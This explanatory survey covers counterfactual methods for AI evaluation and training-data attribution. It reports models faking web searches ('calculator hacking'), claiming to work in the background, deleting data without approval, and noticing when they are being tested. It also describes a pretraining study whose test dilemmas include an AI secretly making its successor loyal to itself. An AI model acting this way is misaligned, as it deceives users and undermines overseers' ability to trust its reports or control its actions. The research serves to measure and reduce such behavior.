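The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied in its own users' conversations (5.4 → 5.4). The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

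r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor is the error from using GPT-5.2's prefixes. The second is the error from any difference between how the simulation and ChatGPT run the model. Suppose the real rate is 40, and GPT-5.4's simulated rate is 10 in its own conversations and 8 in GPT-5.2's. The forecast is then 5 times too low, with a factor of 1.25 from the prefixes and a factor of 4 from the environment. The two errors can also cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

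The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. When GPT-5.4 replies in its own conversations, the earlier replies, the users and the mix of requests all come from the real deployment, so they can't explain the wrong rate. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on software that differed from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. The replay was thus a compound treatment that changed both the model and the software around it.

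This is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than the behavior of future users. A developer can also estimate the environment error before release by replaying the old model in its own conversations. OpenAI did this in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6. The simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.5, and some of the differences were too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

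The error from old prefixes was small, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would be as small for a model with very different abilities. The calculation also doesn't separate the causes of the error. The two sets of conversations differ in the models' earlier replies, users' reactions, the mix of requests and the time of year.

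In a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period, and now think using only the most recent ones might have reduced the error.

### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that release and found that the search would have revealed the behavior before the release. This is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI states that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in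 10 million, so developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

### Simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files, websites and other services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict, such as lost data.

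Williams and colleagues instead had another language model produce the tools' results. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could draw on four sources:

- the original conversation, including the results its commands had returned
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of commands and results from other conversations
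- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then had to tell the real continuation of a task from a simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, with all of them.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that records of the old model's commands help less when the new model takes a very different path. The simulated results may therefore be least reliable where the new model's behavior differs most from the old model's.

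One rough check compares a simulation with later use. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, indicated that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use showed an increase of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than a forecast from old conversations alone.

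OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 Codex tasks, with both models continuing the same prefixes. A monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fairer because it removes any difference in what people ask of each model, but it also leaves out any riskier tasks that staff might give the more capable model.

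### Whether a replay looks like a test

Williams and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from an evaluation, and searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any mention of graders or monitoring. The last column gives the rates in tests designed to reveal deception or sabotage.

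| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replay | Deception and sabotage tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classifies it as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| Reasoning about graders or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

By all three measures, the replay was far closer to real use than the tests were. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might detect as unusual. In coding tasks, it may also detect flaws in the simulated tools.

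The results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring, because its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same replay and 0.76% in the original conversations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% because several models produced the original conversations. It prefers a judging test like the one above, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. That result doesn't show what Astra itself noticed. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. The difference between the models therefore isn't due to suspicion stated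 in their reasoning, though it could still be due to suspicion they left unstated.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers, who can't use OpenAI's private conversations, can use WildChat, the public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations from 2023 and 2024.

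Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three releases, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared with WildChat at a rate similar to real use, although the older models in the original conversations had not behaved this way.

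The average obscures a large difference between categories. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background, were about 37 times as large as errors for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A new model has little chance to misreport a long task if the conversation doesn't include one.

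Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Without the reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the model's uncertainty often appears only in its reasoning.

### Users who adapt

Replaying a single reply leaves out how the user would have responded to it. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Another model plays the user in such a simulation, and it may respond differently from a real person, as the simulated shoppers did. OpenAI runs separate mental health tests with simulated users who respond to the model's replies. These users are deliberately adversarial, so the failure rates don't indicate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

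Some reactions take longer than one conversation. Unhealthy emotional dependence, for example, could plausibly grow over weeks of use. GPT-5.4 was forecast to encourage such dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 32.1, about 3 times as high. Adaptation can't explain the whole error, however, because old prefixes caused an error of at most about 2.5 times in any category.

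Comparing the forecast with real use only partly solves this problem. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026, about one to three weeks after release. Bottou and colleagues expected the effects of ads on users' satisfaction to become measurable only after a few weeks, and described experiments that typically ran for a couple of months. A forecast could match the first weeks of use and still fail to predict what happens after people learn to trust the model with longer or riskier tasks.

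A developer could repeat the comparison after several months and track the mix of requests in the meantime. In the invented example, weighting the old prefixes to reflect the rise in coding requests from 10% to 30% would correct the forecast from 38 to 74. This works only if people still ask for the same kinds of coding help.

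## A model retrained on rewritten training documents

A language model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". Would it still do so if it had never read certain documents? To find out, a researcher has to train another model on altered data, or estimate what such a model would do, and that requires four choices:

- Which documents count. They could be one page that states the fact, all copies of that page, every page that mentions both Paris and France, or every page that mentions either.
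- What happens to them. The researcher can delete them, edit the relevant words, or put other documents in their place.
- Where training restarts. It can start from scratch or from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the unfinished model.
- What stays the same. The new run can keep the original order of documents and random seed, or draw new ones.

Deleting a page moves all later text forward, so the model trains on that text in different batches (the groups of text it learns from at each step). Replacing the page with text of equal length keeps the later text in place but adds new content.

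### Which documents count

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate names for two things people can mean when they ask for data to be removed from a model. Untraining means producing a model like the one that training without the data would have produced. A company needs this when someone asks it to remove her emails, even if the resulting model could still guess some of what they say. Unlearning means removing the influence of all the documents that teach something, including those nobody has identified. A company needs this when it has a few hundred examples of dangerous knowledge and wants the knowledge gone, because retraining without those examples would leave in other documents that teach the same thing.

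Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, S the listed examples and S* all the examples in D that carry the same knowledge. Untraining aims for A(D without S), and unlearning aims for A(D without S*). These targets are the same only if the list is complete, and Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that completing it may be impossible in practice. Removing a whole topic from pretraining data raises the same problem on a large scale.

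In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the list matters. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half. A 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 passages. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

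When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. They searched the training data for a random selection of these completed passages and found near-duplicates of each one. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the passages, the share fell to about 1%. Under the strictest filter, the passages the models still completed were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

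Depending on the filter, then, a model that had "not read this passage" might still recite it in two cases out of five, or almost never. The strict filter also deletes unrelated text that happens to share a common phrase, so it changes the training data more than it seems to.

### Rewriting one stretch of training

Training a large model from scratch for every question would cost too much. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead repeat a short stretch of training:

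1. Select test questions on which the model shows the behavior of interest at some point in training.
2. Match those questions to documents in the stretch of training just before that point.
3. Edit or replace the matched documents.
4. Return to the checkpoint before that stretch, train on the altered documents, and compare the result with a model trained on the original ones.

Nadkarni and colleagues used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data and checkpoints. In the new runs, they kept the original document order and training settings. Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals.

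The first experiment tested whether a model learns a fact from documents that mention both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. For each stretch of training, the researchers selected facts that the model first got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right at later checkpoints. They then replaced either the documents that contained both names or all documents that contained at least one of them.

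| Model and training steps | Facts tested | Documents replaced, both names | Documents replaced, either name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, steps 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, steps 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, steps 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, steps 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

(For the smaller model, the tests with either name covered five fewer facts.)

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the result of always giving the most common answer. Replacing all documents that contained either name kept the model from learning the facts. This second replacement changed up to 53.4% of the tokens, so it could have damaged the model in general. But accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which suggests that it did not.

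Nadkarni and colleagues also did the reverse, moving documents with both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

Another version of the experiment used replacement documents that expressed the same kind of relation, such as a city being a capital, but without the pair of names in question. The effect was similar to that of unrelated documents, so it depended on the specific pair of names.

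### Pronouns and professions

Nadkarni and colleagues edited training documents instead of replacing them. Each test sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. They selected sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fit the stereotype and wrong when it did not. In training documents that mentioned those professions, they then switched the gender of every stereotypical pronoun, for example from "he" to "she" for mostly male professions.

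These edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but less than 1% of tokens. They reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and other sentences in both models, for both male and female professions, and the reduction was larger in the smaller model. The tests were small, with 18 to 91 pairs of sentences.

The edit was also broader than the hypothesis. It changed pronouns throughout a document, whether or not they referred to someone in the profession, which made one gender's pronouns more common overall. Changing only the pronouns that refer to a developer or a nurse might have a different effect.

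### Multiple-choice questions

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find relevant documents for three collections of such questions. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, while DPR scores them by the similarity of numerical representations that a neural network produces. The researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table gives the accuracy on questions that the model had just learned to answer.

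| Model and test | Original documents | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

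Every replacement lowered accuracy, but never to the level in the last column. Adding matched documents raised accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 47.5 points.

The column for the original documents shows how much accuracy changes from noise alone. Nadkarni and colleagues selected only questions the model had answered correctly, yet when they repeated the same training on the same documents in the same order, accuracy was only 78.0% to 89.8%. They attribute such differences to noise from spreading the computation across many chips, and they averaged over three to five runs of each experiment. The missing documents account for 12.7 of the 34.7 points the larger model lost on OpenBookQA, where its accuracy fell from 100% to 65.3%. Without the repeated training on the original documents, a researcher would have attributed the whole drop to the missing documents.

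### Why the effects were partial

The altered stretches were short and began after at least 1,000 steps of training. By then, a checkpoint may already contain much of what the model needs to learn a fact, even if it still answers incorrectly. Nadkarni and colleagues mention earlier documents as a likely reason for the partial effects. They also cite a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues that avoided this problem by removing 30% of a pretraining data set and training from scratch.

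The matching was also imprecise. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents, it found enough information to answer the question in only 9.8% to 61.3% of them, depending on the test and the search method. The searches could also miss documents that express a fact in other words. And a model may infer a fact by combining documents that don't state it. For example, one document might place the Élysée Palace in Paris and another might describe it as the French president's residence, which together suggest that Paris is the capital.

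A partial drop is still evidence that the documents contributed, since a cause need not be the only one. The experiments show that the model would have been less likely to get the fact right at, say, step 2,150 if it had not been trained on the matched documents in the previous 150 steps. They don't rule out that it would have learned the fact later without those documents.

### Counterfactual memorization

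A different approach is to change the whole training set many times and average the results. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is a model trained on S, and M is that model's accuracy at predicting each next token of document x. The score is the average of M over training sets that contain x, minus its average over those that do not. Both averages are also taken over the randomness of training.

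For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models trained on any one document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. Comparing two models that differ by one document would have taken less compute for a single score, but the randomness of training would have hidden the document's effect.

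Unusual texts had the highest scores. For one news report in capital letters, accuracy was 65 percentage points higher among models trained on it than among models that were not. For a report about stock options that shared a template with many other documents, the difference was only 3.6 points. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

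### When a near-duplicate remains

Near-duplicates are correlated training data, and the effect of one can be hidden while the other is in the training set. Suppose two almost identical pages contain the same passage. A model predicts the passage with 90% accuracy if it was trained on at least one of the pages, and 30% if it was trained on neither.

| Pages left in the data | Accuracy on the passage |
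|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Only the first | 90% |
| Only the second | 90% |
| Neither | 30% |

Deleting both pages lowers accuracy by 60 points, but deleting either one alone has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The same thing happened with the patient whose race was clear from both her name and the word "Black".

Counterfactual memorization gives a number in between, because a random subset sometimes leaves out the other page too. If each page is in a training set with probability r, independently of the other, the score is

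90 − [90r + 30(1 − r)] = 60(1 − r).

The score is 45 points if each model trains on a quarter of the data, 30 if it trains on half, and 6 if it trains on 90%. The score therefore depends on the size of the training sets as well as on the page. Zhang and colleagues' scores come from models that each trained on a quarter of the collection. Training on the whole collection would have included more of the duplicates.

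Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* with 1,000 models, each further trained on about half of a set of question-answer pairs. Some pairs were unique, and others had four near-duplicates that differed by one token in the answer.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a record on the model's loss for that record | 1.410 | 0.495 |
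| Overlap between the model's answer and the true one (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Loss measures prediction error, and BLEU runs from 0 to 1. The near-duplicates reduced the measured effect of each record to about a third, but the models reproduced the answers about five times as well. A company that used the first row to judge privacy risk would focus on the wrong records. In the invented example, four near-duplicates would have reduced the score to a sixteenth, so the real ones were not perfect substitutes for each other.

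Meeus and colleagues recommend checking how much every training record influences a text, because several records with similarly large influence are a sign of near-duplicates. Another remedy is to delete similar documents as a group. Liu and colleagues suggest treating similar sequences as one unit when testing what a model was trained on. Gnasso similarly recommends reporting one importance value for a group of correlated features.

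### Influence functions

Nobody can afford to retrain a very large model hundreds of times. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. They give the example slightly less weight, calculate how the best parameters would shift in response, and extrapolate that shift to a weight of zero:

θ(without z) ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

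N is the number of training examples, and L(z) is the model's loss on example z. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how that loss changes with each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the average loss. The parameters move less when the average loss curves more sharply.

For example, a model could be a single number θ fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, where the loss on each data point y is (θ − y)²/2. The best θ is the average, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we need the gradient of its loss at θ = 3, which is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature, which is 1. The estimate is 3 + (−3)/4 = 2.25, while retraining on the other three numbers gives their average, 2. With more data points, the error from extrapolating would be smaller.

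This works because the problem has only one best solution. A neural network can fit the same data in many ways, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions then approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without one example. They identify three differences in the question:

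- Influence functions start from the finished model, whereas retraining usually starts from scratch.
- A damping term, which the calculation needs in practice, keeps the parameters close to their present values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training would change the model even with the same data, and influence functions leave out that change.

The calculation also involves two approximations, but in most of the networks they tested these caused far less of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues call what influence functions do approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters θ that minimize

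(change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the finished model, ε is the weight taken from z, and λ is the strength of the damping. In other words, it makes the finished model worse at one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

To compare these counterfactuals, they removed 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that recognize handwritten digits. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with the actual changes in test loss.

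| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations from twenty examples are imprecise, but the contrast is too large to be an accident. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are more reliable than critics had thought, because they accurately estimate a different quantity. That quantity is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it is less useful to the person who wants her emails removed, since she is asking about a model that never read them.

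Near-duplicates also remain a problem. The PBRF holds predictions on the rest of the training data nearly fixed, so a near-duplicate left in that data helps preserve the model's prediction for the deleted passage.

Later work has adopted this target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to interpret influence estimates for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) measures the accuracy of its estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining.

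### One model or all the models training could produce

Other recent work also takes retraining as the target but disagrees about how to treat randomness. No method can predict from the data how models trained with different seeds will differ, so *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. The aim is to predict how "this specific model" would have behaved with different training data, not how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MAGIC* removes an example by giving it a weight of zero, so all the others keep their places.

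Their method computes how the result depends on each example's weight by working backward through each training step. They tested it by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma 2B, a language model they trained further on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma result applies only to the documents used in this further training, because the model's pretraining stayed the same.

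*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation yields predictions for removing any subset of the data. But these predictions add up the effects of individual examples. Removing either of the two pages alone has no effect, so the predicted effect of deleting both would be zero instead of 60 points. Random removal seldom exposes this error, because removing 1% of the data takes out both pages only about once in 10,000 tries. A high correlation in such tests is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone deliberately deletes every copy.

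The length of the retrained stretch also affects how well predictions match actual retraining. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that predictions correlated with actual retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run of a small language model, but at 0.86 to 0.99 over 100-step stretches from intermediate checkpoints of a somewhat larger model. Nadkarni and colleagues found that fixing the seed and data order may not be enough to reproduce a model when training is split across many chips.

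In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and make randomness part of the target by asking how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce. For example, a model trained with a certain document might score 50 on a test whatever the seed, while a model trained without it scores 20 with half of all seeds and 80 with the other half. Removing the document then changes the distribution of scores, although the mean is still 50.

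- On average, the document has no effect.
- For a model whose seed would have led to a score of 20, the document added 30 points.
- For the distribution, removing the document raises the standard deviation from 0 to 30.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small artificial data set. Removing one example changed the distribution of predictions the most. It made them much more variable from run to run but shifted their average only modestly. Removing a different example changed the average the most.

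*f-INE* (2025) also compares distributions. It defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish training with the example from training without it. It reports that three widely used attribution methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes.

All these definitions assume that removing a document leaves the other documents unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems where this is false because what they learn affects the data they receive next. Removing one early experience can change everything such a system encounters afterward, so a researcher must decide whether to hold the later data fixed or let them change.

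## A model pretrained without discussion of AI

Some questions concern a whole topic rather than a passage or fact that may appear in only a few training documents. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being shut down. Language models learn to predict such text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers later prompt them to act as AI assistants, and a model that has learned to expect AIs to misbehave might then misbehave itself. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. An action is misaligned if it goes against what developers and users intend.

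To test the hypothesis, we need to know how the same model would behave if its training text had not described misbehaving AI. The alternative text could leave out AI altogether, leave out only those descriptions, or rewrite them so that the AIs behave well. These versions may have different effects.

### Four training conditions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then trained them on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. The models differed in what this text contained about AI:

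- Unfiltered: the original text.
- Filtered: the original text without documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI.
- Misbehaving AI added: the original text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- Well-behaved AI added: the original text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action.

The filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues replaced them with random repeats of the documents they kept, so the total amount of text stayed the same. Of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens, 453.5 billion were unique.

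They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 on 136 blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and similar texts, and the other 1,503 on ten chapters of a textbook.

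Other language models wrote the added documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. For each question in the first group, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the aligned action, and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so these served as a held-out test.

To check the questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

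### Results before and after post-training

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Matched" questions are those with corresponding synthetic documents. The last two columns show results after post-training, in which all models learned from the same 2.15 million example conversations and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training text | Matched, before | Held-out, before | Matched, after | Held-out, after |
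|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Before post-training, the results on the matched questions were as the hypothesis predicts. Filtering lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, documents about well-behaved AI lowered them to 9%, and documents about misbehaving AI raised them to 51%. Both reductions also appeared on the held-out questions, but the increase nearly disappeared.

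Post-training changed the order, and the model with added misbehavior now made fewer misaligned choices than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training.

The benefit of filtering also shrank, from 14 percentage points to 4 on the matched questions. The results above are for prompts that didn't describe the model's role. When the prompt added "You are an AI assistant", the benefit was about 10 points.

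The timing of the added documents mattered even more. Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These models saw about a tenth as much synthetic text. Here are their misaligned choices on the matched questions:

| When the documents were added | Misbehaving AI, before post-training | Misbehaving AI, after | Well-behaved AI, before | Well-behaved AI, after |
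|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| After midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 0.9 | 15.2 |

When the documents about misbehaving AI came late in training, they also raised misaligned choices on the held-out questions, to 60% and 68% before post-training. After post-training, the late documents left the model more misaligned than the unfiltered one, while the same kind of document spread throughout training left it less misaligned. Training on such documents therefore has no single effect, even on the same test. The model that received them throughout had as much of this text in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus ten times as much before that, yet it misbehaved less. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

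### Guessing and answer order

A model that answers two-option questions at random picks the misaligned option 50% of the time. The unfiltered model's rate of 45% is close to that, so part of the filter's effect could come from making the model's answers more consistent rather than from changing its predictions about how AIs behave.

A preference for one answer position could have a similar effect. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. Of their own models, the unfiltered one had the strongest preference for one position. Suppose it matched the filtered model except that it chose 20% of its answers by position alone. It would pick its preferred position 60% of the time, which is at the edge of the range for most of their prompts. Its rate of misaligned choices would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30.9,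 or about 35%. Position bias of this size would explain about 4 of the 14 points.

Guessing has the opposite effect on a personality test that Tice and colleagues also ran. The filtered model scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness than the unfiltered one. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an "AI system" should behave, which moved its scores toward chance. An evaluator might have concluded from this test that removing discussion of AI makes models worse.

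### What else differed between the models

The keyword list removed much more than descriptions of misbehaving AI. It flagged any document that mentioned "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", which is also an electrical device, even once. It also flagged documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AIs and other nonhuman beings in conflict with people while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and they accepted many false alarms to do this.

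The terms that most often triggered the filter included "machine learning" and "neural networks". The flagged documents included a news report on a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The filter therefore removed technical writing, science fiction and favorable descriptions of AI as well as unfavorable ones. Even if the filter caused the whole drop from 45% to 31%, we couldn't attribute the drop to the removal of unfavorable descriptions.

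The filtered model also trained on repeated documents. This doesn't seem to have harmed its general ability, since it averaged 48% on seven ability tests after post-training, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. But the lost text or the repeats could still have affected how it answered questions about AI.

Random differences between training runs are another possible cause. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because each took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost about $35,000. Their error bars cover eight variations of the prompt, not repeated training. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but their experiment can't show how much two unfiltered models would have differed. This is less of a concern for the models that received documents only during midtraining, because they started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model.

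The synthetic documents were unusual in that language models wrote them, and they discussed a single decision at length and explained why the AI rejected the other option. The two kinds of added document had similar formats, topics and quantities, so each acts as a control for the other. Before post-training, the rate of misaligned choices differed between these two conditions by 42 points on matched questions and by 34 points on held-out ones. Style alone can't explain such gaps, so the AIs' choices in the documents must have mattered.

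Even so, the models may have learned which kind of option to choose in this type of dilemma rather than how AIs behave. The held-out questions only partly address this, because the same model wrote them in the same two-option format and on related subjects.

Results with fiction also suggest that similarity to the test mattered. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They also tried stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents based on the test questions. They acknowledge that those documents' close match to the test may be the main reason. Another possible reason is that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery.

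Finally, the effect of the filter depended on the other documents in the training set:

| Misaligned choices, matched questions | Nothing added | Well-behaved AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% |

Filtering lowered the figure in the first column by 14 points and the figure in the second by 5. After post-training, the second difference reversed slightly, with 13.2% for the unfiltered model and 15.6% for the filtered one. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering adds too little to justify the effort once the good examples are included.

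### Control conditions that would separate the explanations

Removing a topic needs a baseline, just as changing a patient's gender does. Tice and colleagues report no condition that removed unrelated text, but several additional models would help to separate the explanations:

- Remove a random 9.3% of documents and replace them with repeats. Any change would come from repetition, lost text or chance.
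- Remove an equal amount of technical writing and fiction that doesn't mention AI. This would show the effect of losing those kinds of text.
- Remove only descriptions of misbehaving AI and keep the neutral and favorable ones. This is closest to the original hypothesis.
- Add documents in which human employees face the same dilemmas and choose well. If these worked as well as the documents about AI, the model would have learned what to choose, not what to expect of AIs.

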